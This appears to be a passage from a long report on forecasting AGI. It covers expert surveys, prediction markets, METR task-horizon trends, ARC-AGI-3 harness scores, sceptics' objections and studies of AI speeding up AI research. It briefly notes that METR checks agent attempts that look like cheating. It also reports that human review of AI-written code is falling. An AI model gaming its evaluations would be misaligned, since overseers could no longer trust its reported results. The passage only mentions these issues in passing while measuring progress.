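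The advantage of a standing panel is that it can show whether people change their minds. AI Impacts recruits afresh for each round, so its medians can move because different people answered. *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022) reports a 2019 survey that went back to earlier respondents, to its knowledge the first to do so for AI forecasts. The institute can do this routinely. In mid-2025 and again in spring 2026, the same 264 experts and superforecasters rated how much AI would affect society by 2040, on a scale where electricity ranks at 8 and agriculture at 9. The experts' average rose slightly, from 7.86 to 8.06, as did the superforecasters', from 7.50 to 7.89.

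### Metaculus

On Metaculus anybody can enter a forecast and revise it at any time, so its medians respond to news faster than a survey does. Sarma and colleagues record that by 2025 its users had gone from expecting AGI in about fifty years to expecting it in about five. But forecasts have also moved later. For the first general AI system, 80,000 Hours reported a median of 2031 in December 2024, and by early 2026 it was about 2033. On 26 July 2026, Metaculus's list of questions showed a median of October 2032 for that question and August 2028 for an easier one about "weakly general" AI.

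Each of these questions defines AGI by its own set of tests. The stricter one requires a single system to pass a long Turing test, assemble a model car from instructions, and do well on tests of knowledge and programming, though an AI could transform science without being able to assemble a model car. The easier one includes a Turing test of the type used for the Loebner Prize, a contest that no longer runs, so forecasters have to guess when somebody will carry out the tests as well as when an AI could pass them.

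### Enthusiasts who were too early

In 1909 the historian Henry Adams concluded that progress would become "a straight line to infinity" by 2025 at the latest. *Making AI Inevitable* (Fisher and Severini, 2025) describes how he started from the rate at which coal output doubled and extended the pattern to technology and then to thought.

The best-known failed predictions date from the first decades of AI research. In 1957 Herbert Simon, one of the field's founders, predicted that a computer would be the world chess champion within ten years. IBM's Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov in 1997, thirty years after the deadline. In 1965 Simon wrote that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a man can do. Marvin Minsky, who co-founded the AI laboratory at MIT, wrote in 1967 that the problem of creating artificial intelligence would be substantially solved within a generation. In 1970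 the magazine *Life* quoted him as expecting a machine with the general intelligence of an average person in three to eight years, though he later disputed the quotation.

Simon's and Minsky's predictions weren't typical even then. Müller and Bostrom reproduce a poll that the AI researcher Donald Michie took in 1972 of 67 British and American computer scientists. Asked how long it would take computers to show intelligence at an adult human level, only 1 per cent chose ten years, 17 per cent chose twenty, and a quarter chose more than fifty. So the field's most famous predictions are a poor guide to what its researchers believed, perhaps because cautious forecasts are less likely to be remembered.

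Opinion was even more sceptical in 2006, at a Dartmouth conference marking AI's fiftieth anniversary. Of 123 participants asked for the earliest date at which machines could simulate every aspect of human intelligence, 41 per cent said more than fifty years away and another 41 per cent said never.

The AI Impacts results no longer fit the common joke that AGI is always about 25 years away, although Müller and Bostrom note that predictions do tend to cluster there. In those results, the expected wait has shrunk by much more than one year per calendar year. If researchers were only repeating the same comfortable interval, their predicted date would have moved later by about a year every year.

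### Forecasters who were too cautious

Between June and October 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, a forecasting contest with 89 superforecasters and 80 experts. One question asked when an AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad, the leading contest for school students. The superforecasters' answers implied a 2.3 per cent chance of this happening by 2025, and the experts' answers implied 8.6 per cent. Systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached the gold-medal standard in July 2025.

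The forecasters also underestimated AI on three widely used tests of mathematics, general knowledge and reading. When the institute compared the forecasts with events in 2025, it found that superforecasters had given an average probability of about 10 per cent to the results on these tests and the olympiad question, and the experts about 25 per cent. People who worried about AI also made cautious forecasts. In early 2022 Paul Christiano put the chance of an AI winning olympiad gold by 2025 at about 8 per cent. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long warned that AI could kill everyone, put it at 16 per cent or more.

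Forecasters may still be too cautious. In spring 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute asked experts how long a software task, measured by the time it takes a skilled person, AI would be able to complete with 80 per cent success by the end of the year. The best result when the survey opened was 1.5 hours, and the median expert predicted 3.4 hours. Before the survey closed, METR had already measured 3.1 hours for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model. Respondents to the 2023 AI Impacts survey expected AI to take another 22 years to prove theorems that top mathematics journals would publish. The mathematical results of 2026 make that estimate look much too long.

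### How the authors of AI 2027 graded themselves

*AI 2027* came out in April 2025 and made unusually specific predictions, many with numbers and dates. Early in 2026 its authors checked the ones for 2025. They judged that measurable progress had been roughly two-thirds as fast as in their scenario. For example, they had expected AI agents to score 85 per cent by mid-2025 on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software repairs, but the best published scores for a single attempt were about 75 per cent. They judged that most of the events they had described in general terms were on schedule.

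An event that the scenario places 24 months after publication would take 36 months at two-thirds speed. That would move the predicted arrival of AGI from 2027 to 2028, still far earlier than any of the survey medians. But this assumes that the pace stays at two-thirds. Most of the scenario's speed comes from AI's contribution to AI research, which had hardly begun in 2025, so that year's results test only the slowest part of the scenario. If AI contributed less than predicted, the delay would grow well beyond a year.

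The forecasters graded their own predictions and had to decide how much weight to give each one. They did at least publish predictions that could be proved wrong, and they reported an error that counted against their scenario.

### Sceptics' predictions that have come due

The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus attacked the early AI enthusiasts in a 1965 paper for RAND, and he was right that they had badly underestimated the difficulty. He also wrote that no chess program could play at even an amateur level. Two years later, a program from MIT beat him at chess. Dreyfus said he had only been describing the programs of the time. That was what he had written, but his opponents had understandably read it as a claim about what computers could do.

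In *Gödel, Escher, Bach* (1979), Douglas Hofstadter speculated that any program able to beat everyone at chess would have to be generally intelligent, and might get bored of chess. Deep Blue refuted this in 1997 by beating the world champion, Garry Kasparov, even though it could only play chess.

In a January 2022 interview, LeCun said that a model trained only on text, however powerful, would never learn that an object on a table moves when somebody pushes the table. Within about a year, language models were answering such questions correctly. His example was about what models would learn to predict, though he can still say that they have no real understanding of tables. In January 2023, after ChatGPT earned a D on his midterm, the economist Bryan Caplan bet that no AI would get A's on five out of six of his exams by 2029. Less than three months later, GPT-4 got an A on one of his exams.

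Marcus has done better with short-range forecasts. In spring 2024 he predicted that by the end of the year there would be no GPT-5, or a disappointing one, that several companies would have models at about the level of GPT-4, and that nobody would have a reliable fix for hallucination. All three predictions were correct. That autumn, though, OpenAI released its first model trained to reason at length before answering, which opened a new way to improve models at mathematics and programming.

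In these cases the sceptics were most accurate when they predicted that other people's deadlines would be missed, and least accurate when they named a task that machines couldn't do. A handful of well-known examples can't establish this as a rule, but it would make sense, because a deadline can be missed for many reasons, while a single program can disprove a claim that machines can't do something.

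### From benchmarks to a date for AGI

The tournament gives some reason to trust its experts over its superforecasters on AI. The experts gave the olympiad result a probability of 8.6%, 3.7 times the superforecasters' 2.3%. Someone who had trusted the two groups equally should now favour the experts by 79 to 21, at least on similar questions. Repeating this step for each of the other three results and multiplying would overstate the evidence, because the same improvement in language models lay behind all four, making them closer to one surprise than to four.

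The institute also checked whether short-range accuracy was related to how likely a forecaster thought a long-term catastrophe was, and found no clear relation. Adopting the opinions of the best forecasters of 2022 therefore can't settle the larger dispute.

A good record of predicting benchmark scores shows that someone understands how quickly those scores rise. To predict when AGI will arrive, they also need to know which scores would amount to AGI, and whether machines will gain the remaining abilities in the same way as they gained the current ones. An expert could predict every result in mathematics and programming for ten years and still be wrong about these questions, as Deutsch would expect. But a sceptic who thought a result unlikely because it seemed to need real understanding has lost some of the evidence for a late date if machines have since achieved it.

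The AI Impacts date has moved earlier in every round, from 2061 to 2060, 2047 and 2042. Forecasters who can see that their date will probably keep moving earlier should move it now, so this pattern is some evidence that researchers have been adjusting too slowly. But there have been only three revisions, and Metaculus users, who can update daily, have recently moved in both directions.

Sarma and colleagues say that the field lacks the resolved forecasts needed to check anyone's calibration, meaning whether events that a person gives a 30 per cent chance happen about 30 per cent of the time. The long-range forecasts that have resolved are also a biased sample. Simon's prediction of machines that could do any human work failed in 1985, but a prediction that AGI won't arrive before 2100 can't fail until AGI exists. Until then, every failed date for AGI will have been too early, even if most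 people's dates are too late.

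## Capability trends and what sceptics say they leave out

Forecasters can also measure how quickly AI is improving and extend the trend. They most often cite METR's measurements of the length of task that AI can complete. According to Transformer's *Against the METR graph*, the AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, has called this measure the best benchmark available for extrapolating to very capable AI. Sceptics doubt that the tasks resemble real work, or that the growth can last.

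### How METR measures a time horizon

METR introduced the measure in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025). For most tasks, METR pays programmers and specialists in machine learning or cybersecurity, with about five years' experience on average, to do the work as fast as they can. The task's length is the geometric mean of their successful times. An AI agent then attempts each task six times. Software scores the attempts, and people check any that look like cheating.

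METR fits a curve to the results to estimate the agent's chance of success, p, on a task that takes a person time t. One way to write the curve is:

p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^s)

Here h is the 50 per cent time horizon, because p is one half when t equals h. The exponent s sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. An agent with h = 2 hours and s = 1 would complete 80 per cent of half-hour tasks and 20 per cent of eight-hour tasks.

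In *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR warns against several misreadings of its time horizons. The horizon describes how hard a task is, not how long an agent takes, and agents usually finish much faster than people. A thousand one-hour problems don't make a thousand-hour task, since a thousand people could solve them at once. The people METR times are also new to the project, so a two-hour task is one that a new employee could do in two hours. Someone who knew the code might need far less time.

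### Doubling every four months or every seven

METR (2026) put the horizon at 3.5 minutes for GPT-4 (March 2023), 60 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet (February 2025) and 320 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025). In March 2026 it corrected a statistical mistake, and the correction lowered recent values by up to 20 per cent. Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) reached about 12 hours, according to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (June 2026). METR tested a preview of Claude Mythos in March and said only that its horizon was at least 16 hours.

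The estimated doubling time depends on which models are included. It is 196 days for all models since 2019, 131 days for those since 2023, and 89 days for those since 2024. It also depends on the tasks. On METR's previous set of tasks, the doubling time since 2023 was 165 days, for mostly the same models. GPT-4 scored lower on the new tasks and GPT-5 scored higher, which made the trend line between them steeper.

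METR called values above 16 hours unreliable because it had too few long tasks. Of the 228 tasks in its January set, 31 would take a person eight hours or more, but METR had timed people on only five of those, and the other 26 lengths were estimates. When a model completes nearly every task, the task length at which it would succeed half the time depends on a few failures and on the assumed shape of the curve beyond them. Even for Opus 4.5, the confidence interval ran from just under 3 hours to just over 12.

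*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 20 November 2026) reports results from a new set of much longer tasks. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) relays The Information's account of the findings. According to that account, GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and the horizon doubles every 3.6 months.

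### From 16 hours to a working month

Going from 16 hours to a working month, about 167 hours, takes 3.4 doublings. That is 14 months if each doubling takes four months, or 24 months if each takes seven. The table shows when each of three different starting measurements would reach 167 hours.

| Starting point | Doubling every four months | Doubling every seven months |
|---|---|---|
| 16 hours at 50 per cent success, March 2026 | May 2027 | March 2028 |
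| 40 hours at 50 per cent success, September 2026 | May 2027 | November 2027 |
| 3.1 hours at 80 per cent success, March 2026 | February 2028 | July 2029 |

GPT-6 Astra reached a time horizon of 40 hours, a working week, in September, which allows a rough test of the two rates. Starting from Mythos's 16 hours, the horizon would have reached 40 hours in August at the faster rate and in December at the slower one, so the faster rate fits better. But 16 hours was only a minimum for Mythos. If its true horizon was 25 hours, the horizon has since been doubling only every eight or nine months.

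The bottom row uses the same Mythos preview as the top row but requires it to succeed more often. At the four-month rate, that delays the date by nine months, almost as much as switching to the slower rate does.

Predicting a date for AGI from these trends requires assuming that the measured tasks represent the work that matters, and that whatever caused the trends will keep operating. Deutsch would reject the first assumption, since he thinks progress in AI isn't progress towards AGI. Other sceptics make more specific objections, many of which can be tested against new results.

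### The Epoch Capabilities Index

The Epoch Capabilities Index is a check that doesn't depend on METR's tasks. Epoch AI uses a statistical method to jointly estimate how hard each test is and how capable each model is, so it can compare models that were tested on different things. By Epoch's figures, GPT-5 scored 150 in August 2025 and GPT-6 Astra scored 167 in September 2026.

Epoch puts the pace at about 14 points a year since late 2024. OpenAI's version of the index shows 16.4 points a year since August 2025, according to the Russian news report *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026). In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the technology writer Ramez Naam cites a rule of thumb that about five points correspond to one doubling of the 80 per cent horizon. By that rule, the horizon doubles every 4.3 months at Epoch's pace and every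 3.7 months at OpenAI's.

Epoch's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* also found that the best score grew about 90 per cent faster after April 2024 than before. The earlier pace, about half as fast, implies a doubling roughly every eight months, close to METR's older trend. So both Epoch's index and METR's results show progress speeding up in 2024, when companies began training models to reason at length. The agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because the rule of thumb comes from models that METR had tested.

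The index also can't show how much closer AI is to AGI, because its points, unlike hours of work, have no natural meaning.

### One model, two scores on ARC-AGI-3

ARC-AGI-3 tests whether AI can learn something unfamiliar. The test consists of two-dimensional puzzle games without instructions, so a player has to discover the rules and the goal by acting. The score depends on how many actions the player needs compared with people. The ARC Prize Foundation, which Chollet co-founded after arguing that intelligence lies in learning new skills efficiently, released the test in March 2026. The best model at the time scored about 0.5 per cent.

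ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7 per cent in September with the Standard harness and 99.9 per cent with the Provider Adapter harness. A harness is the software that passes information between a model and its task. The Standard harness is the same for every company's model and lets the model carry forward notes that it selects. The Provider Adapter harness uses features that OpenAI designed for its own models.

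OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) shows how much this matters. An earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored three times as high once it could keep its previous reasoning and replace old parts of a long record with a summary. With both settings on, Sol completed all six levels of a game in which no leading model had got past the first level on the official set-up.

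The 62.7 score is better for comparing companies, because the conditions were equal, while the 99.9 better shows what a customer can get the system to do. Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* reports that Astra used about half as many actions per level as people did, which is hard to explain by memorisation. ARC Prize's organisers nonetheless say that a perfect score wouldn't prove AGI, because the games are closed worlds in which the same action always has the same effect.

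The gap had narrowed only slightly by late November. The blogger thezvi, in *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, quotes ARC Prize's results for GPT-6.2 Astra, which scored 70.3 per cent with the Standard harness and 100 per cent with the other.

### Marcus on reliability

Gary Marcus objects that succeeding half the time isn't reliability. METR replies that it would need far more tasks, and very short ones, to measure a 99 per cent horizon. It adds that the trends at 50 and 80 per cent success are very similar.

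The horizons differ greatly by success rate, though. The Mythos preview's horizon was at least 16 hours at a 50 per cent success rate and 3.1 hours at 80 per cent. A curve through those two points gives about 70 minutes at 90 per cent and 4 minutes at 99 per cent. The 99 per cent figure lies far outside the data, and a few faulty tasks could distort it, but it illustrates how a model can complete some two-day tasks and still be unsafe to leave unsupervised for an hour.

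Some of this unreliability is systematic. When METR's GPT-5 agent attempted tasks of between 90 minutes and 3 hours, it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest. An employer who knew which tasks it always succeeded on could rely on it for those, but otherwise someone would have to check all of its work.

Success rates are also lower on real work. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that between March and October, the company's agents improved from completing 23 per cent of its researchers' two-to-four-hour tasks to 46 per cent, and from 13 to 35 per cent of four-to-eight-hour tasks. Naam calculates that AI reaches 80 per cent success only on tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google, and says the gap between these figures and METR's trend is growing.

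Fitting METR's type of curve to OpenAI's four percentages helps to explain Naam's finding. The 50 per cent horizon rises from about 50 minutes in March to 2.2 hours in October, doubling every five months, while the 80 per cent horizon rises only from 13 minutes to 16. On this rough calculation, OpenAI's agents learned to do much longer tasks some of the time without becoming much more reliable on short ones.

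OpenAI's figures differ from METR's partly because the two measure task length differently. METR times people who are new to a project, and an expert who knows it may finish up to ten times as fast, so a task that METR counts as ten hours of work might count as one at OpenAI. OpenAI also warns that its staff may have changed which tasks they gave to agents. If they handed over harder tasks as the models improved, the percentages understate the progress.

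Marcus's older claims have held up less well than his complaint about reliability. His 2022 essay *Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall* came out a year before GPT-4, whose horizon of 3.5 minutes now looks tiny. He can reply that today's systems also write and run ordinary code, which makes them closer to the hybrid of neural networks and symbolic programs that he recommended. In 2022 he also offered Elon Musk a bet that by 2029 AI would manage no more than two of five feats. One was translating mathematical proofs from ordinary language into a form that software can check, and AI systems did a good deal of that in 2026. Another was cooking competently in an unfamiliar kitchen, which still looks a long way off.

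### LeCun on world models

Yann LeCun says language models lack a world model, an internal picture of how things work that would let them predict the results of their actions and plan. He thinks text contains too little information for them to learn one. He estimates that a four-year-old has been awake for 16,000 hours and takes in about two million bytes a second through the eyes, or roughly 10^14 bytes in total. That is about as much data as all the text used to train a large language model.

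Most of what a child sees hardly changes from one second to the next, so the number of bytes overstates how much there is to learn. People blind from birth also understand the world well. But they can still push and lift things with their bodies, so neither objection refutes LeCun's point about acting.

He also made a mathematical argument that the results of newer models contradict. A language model produces one token at a time. If each token had an independent chance e of ruining the answer, the chance of a correct answer n tokens long would be (1 − e)^n. With e at one in a thousand, a thousand-token answer would be right 37 per cent of the time and a ten-thousand-token answer almost never. Yet models now write far more than ten thousand tokens while solving a hard problem, and the extra length improves their results because they correct mistakes along the way, which the formula leaves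 out.

Mistakes still build up over long tasks. In 2025 Toby Ord showed that METR's early results roughly fitted a constant risk of failure per minute of work. If so, each doubling of the horizon means the risk per minute has halved, so the risk isn't a fixed property of language models.

ARC-AGI-3 is evidence against the broader claim, since a player can't finish a game efficiently without working out how its world responds. But those worlds are small and perfectly predictable. GPT-6.2 Astra scored 41 per cent on Ember-0, a robotics test that thezvi cites, up from a previous best of 20. LeCun's doubts about machines in the physical world therefore still stand, though the case for them is weaker than it was.

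### Sutton on learning from experience

Richard Sutton, who shared a Turing Award for his work on reinforcement learning, argued in a September 2025 interview with Patel that language models learn what a person would say, whereas animals learn what will happen. A squirrel tries something and finds out whether it gets the nut. In his view, a model that predicts the next word has no goal outside the text, so it gets no feedback from the world when it is wrong.

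This describes the first stage of training well, but not the later reinforcement learning on checkable problems, where the model does have a goal and does learn from the result. Much of the models' progress in mathematics and programming since 2024 came from this later training.

Sutton's objection is stronger for tasks whose answers can't be checked automatically, such as choosing a research direction, where the choice may take years to prove right. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) describes two tests of judgement that METR added in November. In one, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people. In the other, they designed new tests of AI. According to the report, METR's staff considered none of these designs useful, but METR rated the newest models "borderline above the bar", compared with "clearly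 below the bar" a year earlier. The models improved either way, but the two findings are hard to reconcile unless the bar was lower than usefulness.

OpenAI's figures suggest that agents' success depends on more than whether their work can be checked automatically. Its agents succeeded in 79 per cent of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, but in only 25 per cent that involved writing code to run finished models efficiently. Engineers can test such code, so the low success rate must have other causes, such as how much an agent has to know about the company's systems.

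### Karpathy on continual learning

In an October 2025 interview, Andrej Karpathy raised the concern that people can't simply tell a model something and expect it to remember. Training fixes a model's parameters, and using the model doesn't change them. A model therefore starts each job with the same parameters, however many times it has done that job, whereas a new employee who makes a mistake on Monday should do better on Friday.

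Developers work around this by letting a model keep notes and summaries. Results on ARC-AGI-3 show that such a memory can help a lot, even when the model's parameters stay the same. But notes suit facts better than skills. A beginner couldn't play the violin just by reading a violinist's notes from a year of practice. How far written memory can replace practice in office work is an open question, and it matters more as tasks get longer. METR compares models with people new to a project, who would learn a great deal during a month-long task.

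Karpathy disagrees with Sutton about imitation. He thinks training on human text gives models a head start, as evolution does for animals, though more crudely, so he expects developers to add the missing abilities to current models.

Some of the faults he listed in 2025 have shrunk quickly. He said agents couldn't use a computer properly, but GPT-6.2 Sol now scores 82 per cent on a test of using a web browser, according to thezvi. He had also found agents of little help with unusual code, but in January 2026 he wrote that within about two months he had gone from doing most of his programming by hand to having agents do about 80 per cent of it. The lack of continual learning has changed least.

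He also warned that each extra "nine" of reliability, from 90 per cent to 99 and then 99.9, takes about as much work as the last. The curve through the Mythos figures similarly implies that, for a task of fixed length, each nine requires about four more doublings of the horizon. Four doublings take 16 months at the faster rate and 28 at the slower.

### Ord on the cost of further scaling

Ord accepts that the trend is real but doubts that its causes can persist. Developers have improved models since 2024 mainly by adding reinforcement learning and by letting models think for longer before answering. Ord used charts that OpenAI published with its first reasoning model to calculate how much more computation each method needed. Raising the model's score on a mathematics contest from about 20 to 80 per cent took roughly 100 times as much computation through longer thinking, or 10,000 times as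 much through more reinforcement learning.

Companies could afford such increases because spending on reinforcement learning started from almost nothing. Suppose the first stage of training costs 100 million dollars and reinforcement learning costs 10,000. Multiplying the spending on reinforcement learning by a thousand adds only about 10 million to the bill. The next tenfold increase brings the total to 200 million, and the one after that to 1.1 billion. If each tenfold increase improves the model by the same amount, each improvement costs ten times as much as the last, and further gains soon become prohibitively expensive.

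Customers pay for longer thinking every time they use the model. At list prices, OpenAI's median researcher used about 2,400 dollars' worth of AI a day in October, 62 per cent more than in September. Naam also cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who found that higher spending and other inputs appear to explain much of the recent acceleration at Anthropic. If the horizon doubles only because companies pay more, it will stop doubling when they can't afford to keep increasing their spending.

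The usual reply is that developers keep finding cheaper ways to get the same result. GPT-6.2 Sol scored 98.2 per cent on ARC-AGI-3 for 1,500 dollars with OpenAI's harness, while the larger Astra model scored 100 per cent for 4,100 dollars. Better algorithms can offset rising costs as long as developers keep finding them, and AI may now be helping to find them. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) reports METR's very rough estimate that progress at Anthropic is already twice as fast as in previous years, mostly because of AI.

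In a 2026 discussion on the Effective Altruism Forum, Ord said he expected "appreciable slowing in 2027+". Neither METR's horizons nor Epoch's index had slowed by November 2026, but he hadn't predicted that they would by then. If he is right, the doubling time should lengthen during 2027 even as companies spend more, but it should shorten if AI's contribution to its own development is growing quickly enough to offset the cost.

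## Measurements of how far AI speeds up AI research

If the cost of further scaling keeps rising, as Ord expects, progress will slow unless AI helps researchers find improvements faster. Researchers have tried to measure this effect using experiments on programmers, workplace records, and figures AI companies publish about themselves. By 2026 most of these sources showed AI speeding up coding. They provide much less evidence on whether AI research as a whole has sped up, which a takeoff depends on.

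### METR's randomised trial

*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) describes a trial that METR ran from February to June 2025. Sixteen programmers worked on open-source projects, whose code anyone can read and help to improve. On average, they had five years' experience with their project, which had over a million lines of code. METR paid them $150 an hour to do 246 tasks that the projects needed, such as fixing bugs. The tasks took two hours on average.

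The developers first listed their tasks and estimated how long each would take with and without AI. A random draw then decided whether they could use AI on each task. When AI was allowed, they could use any tool or none, and most used the code editor Cursor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet. Because they defined the tasks before the draw, they couldn't make AI look more productive by splitting the work into smaller pieces.

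Tasks took 19 per cent longer when the developers could use AI, with a confidence interval from 2 to 39 per cent. The developers had expected AI to cut their time by 24 per cent. Economists and machine learning experts who forecast the result had expected cuts of 39 and 38 per cent respectively.

Screen recordings help explain the slowdown. When using AI, developers spent less of their time writing code and looking things up, and more of it writing instructions, waiting for answers and checking them. They accepted fewer than 44 per cent of the AI's suggestions. The slowdown was also greater on tasks they knew well, where they needed the least help. Becker and colleagues caution that AI might speed up people starting a new project or working on unfamiliar code.

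The tools in this trial are now obsolete, but its results are still a reason to distrust surveys that ask researchers how much AI helps them. After weeks of using AI, the developers believed it had saved them 20 per cent of their time, when it had not made them faster.

### When developers would not work without AI

METR started a second trial in August 2025 with ten of the original developers and 47 new ones, who did more than 800 tasks. METR (2026) estimates that AI cut the original developers' time by 18 per cent and the new developers' time by 4 per cent. The confidence intervals run from 38 per cent less time to 9 per cent more for the original developers, and from 15 per cent less to 9 per cent more for the new ones, so neither result rules out a slowdown.

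METR considers these estimates unreliable because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some refused to take part, and between 30 and 50 per cent of participants said they had held back some tasks in case they were randomly assigned to do them without AI. One avoided tasks that would take two hours with AI and twenty without it.

Holding back even one such task from a trial can hide a large effect. Suppose a developer has ten tasks. Nine take two hours with or without AI, and the tenth takes two hours with AI or twenty without. All ten take 20 hours with AI and 38 without, a saving of 47 per cent. If the developer holds back the tenth, the trial shows no saving.

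A pay cut to 50 dollars an hour probably made the problem worse. Developers who ran several agents at once also found it hard to say how long any one task had taken. METR thinks AI probably sped developers up more in early 2026 than a year earlier, but calls its data very weak evidence of how much.

The developers' reluctance doesn't prove that AI made them much faster. Some people in the first trial said working with AI took less effort, and someone might reasonably prefer an easier two hours to a harder hour and a half.

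### One company's attempt to double its output

Workplace records avoid this problem because nobody has to give up AI for a study. In June 2025 the chief technology officer of a mid-sized software company told its engineers to use AI to double their output within a year. He measured output in pull requests, which are batches of code changes that a programmer submits for colleagues to check before adding them to the product.

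*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied 802 developers at one company from January 2024 to April 2026. The average active developer went from 21.2 pull requests a month to 44.3, or 2.09 times as many. The pull requests also got larger, so the increase didn't come just from developers splitting their work into smaller pieces.

AI may not have caused the whole increase. To isolate its effect, He and colleagues compared each developer's output before and after they started using AI, and allowed for changes that affected everyone in the same month. Their main estimate is that AI raised output to 1.46 times its earlier level. Starting to use it brought a gain of about 12 per cent, and the rest came as developers used it more. Two other methods gave average gains of 14 and 18 per cent, neither statistically significant at the usual level. The researchers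 think these methods understate an effect that grows with use.

The gain was 44 per cent in code repositories created since 2022, but 12 per cent in older ones, too small to distinguish from chance. This may partly explain METR's first result, since the developers in that study worked on old and complicated projects.

The company's total number of pull requests grew 3.1-fold while the number of people reviewing them grew 1.5-fold, so each reviewer had about twice as many to check. The share of pull requests that a person reviewed fell from 89 to 68 per cent, and the share that a person commented on in writing fell from 39 to 21 per cent. Programs did much of the checking instead. Developers didn't have to undo a larger share of changes afterwards, which suggests that quality hadn't suddenly collapsed, but this measure would miss problems that take longer to appear.

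The company also didn't limit spending on AI tools. Its spending on one of them, Claude Code, rose from $42 to $856 per developer per month between July 2025 and April 2026. He and his colleagues therefore regard their estimates as an upper bound on what a typical company should expect.

Neither METR nor He and colleagues studied AI research itself. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) comes closer by analysing public code from 224 organisations that work on AI. By the end of the period studied, at least 17 per cent of pull requests showed traces of AI use. People typically reviewed these pull requests about 8 percentage points less often than others. But the gap disappears when the analysis weights the figures by contributor, so a few prolific users of AI may account for it.

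### Why much faster coding may barely speed up a project

In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) tracked more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code, and counted their commits (saved sets of changes). Tools that complete a line of code raised the number of commits by 40 per cent. The cumulative gain reached 140 per cent with agents that work alongside a programmer, and 180 per cent with agents that work on their own.

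Much less of the gain reached users. According to MIT Sloan, the developers produced only 50 per cent more projects and 30 per cent more releases. More new apps appeared in app stores, but people didn't download more apps overall.

Suppose a research project takes 100 days, of which researchers spend 50 on coding and 50 on choosing what to try, waiting for experiments and interpreting the results. If AI makes the coding ten times as fast, coding takes 5 days and everything else still takes 50, so the project takes 55 days and goes about 1.8 times as fast. Even if coding took no time, the project would go only twice as fast.

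Computer scientists call this Amdahl's law. If a share p of the work becomes k times as fast, the whole becomes S times as fast, where:

S = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/k)

| Share of the work that AI speeds up | That share goes 10 times as fast | That share goes 100 times as fast | That share takes no time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 per cent | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 80 per cent | 3.6 | 4.8 | 5 |
| 95 per cent | 6.9 | 16.8 | 20 |

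People who expect a takeoff can accept Amdahl's law, because AI can also spread to more stages of the work. If AI does its share of the work ten times faster, raising that share from 50 to 80 per cent only doubles the overall pace, but the last few per cent bring large gains. Progress could therefore look modest for years and then speed up sharply as AI took over the final stages. The Decoder reports that Anthropic thinks it may be heading for a future where a company of 100 people does the work of 10,000 or more, with people still setting the direction. By Amdahl's law, that hundredfold gain would require AI to take over at least 99 per cent of the work.

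Demirer and colleagues also put the elasticity of substitution between AI and human effort in producing software at 0.25, which means that one is a poor substitute for the other. In a standard economic formula that gives AI and human effort equal weight at the start, multiplying AI effort by ten raises output by only 26 per cent, and further increases add almost nothing. The gain is smaller than in the example above because the formula holds human effort fixed, whereas the researchers in the example can spend the time they save on other stages.

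This estimate describes companies that were still organised around human programmers, and they may learn to use AI better. An AI company also doesn't need customers to download its research code, though somebody still has to check that the code works. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that human code review has become the constraint at Anthropic, which the company calls an example of Amdahl's law.

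### What AI companies report about themselves

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* argues that public tests can't reveal how much AI speeds up AI development, so the evidence has to come from inside AI companies. Outsiders can't check most of that evidence, and the companies choose what to measure and publish.

In September 2026 Anthropic reported that the share of its AI research and development that Claude "leads" had risen from under 1 per cent in February to 26 per cent in August. Humans still supervised this work. Anthropic used its own models to classify which work Claude had led, so the figure would be too high if those models overestimated Claude's contribution.

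The same month, OpenAI claimed to have built an "automated research intern", meaning an AI that can do clearly specified research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. By mid-August, its research staff were using 3.1 eight-hour days of agent time for every day that a person worked. eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* points out that this figure shows how much work OpenAI gives to agents, not how many researchers they could replace. The figure counts the time agents spend working whether or not they succeed.

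OpenAI's other figures show that the work still depended on people. People intervened at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. High-level planning made up a tiny fraction of what the agents produced. Researchers were running more experiments per person than at any time since OpenAI began counting in January 2025, but they also had much more computing power. OpenAI writes that overall progress probably won't keep pace with these measures.

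Ramez Naam is more sceptical. In *Where's the 'intelligence explosion'?* (September 2026), he reads OpenAI's data on real research tasks as showing flat performance. OpenAI says its agents' success rates generally rose between January and July. OpenAI's later figures partly support both readings, since they suggest that agents got better at long tasks without becoming much more reliable on short ones. Researchers got help with harder tasks but still had to check the results.

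### Giving an agent a whole research question

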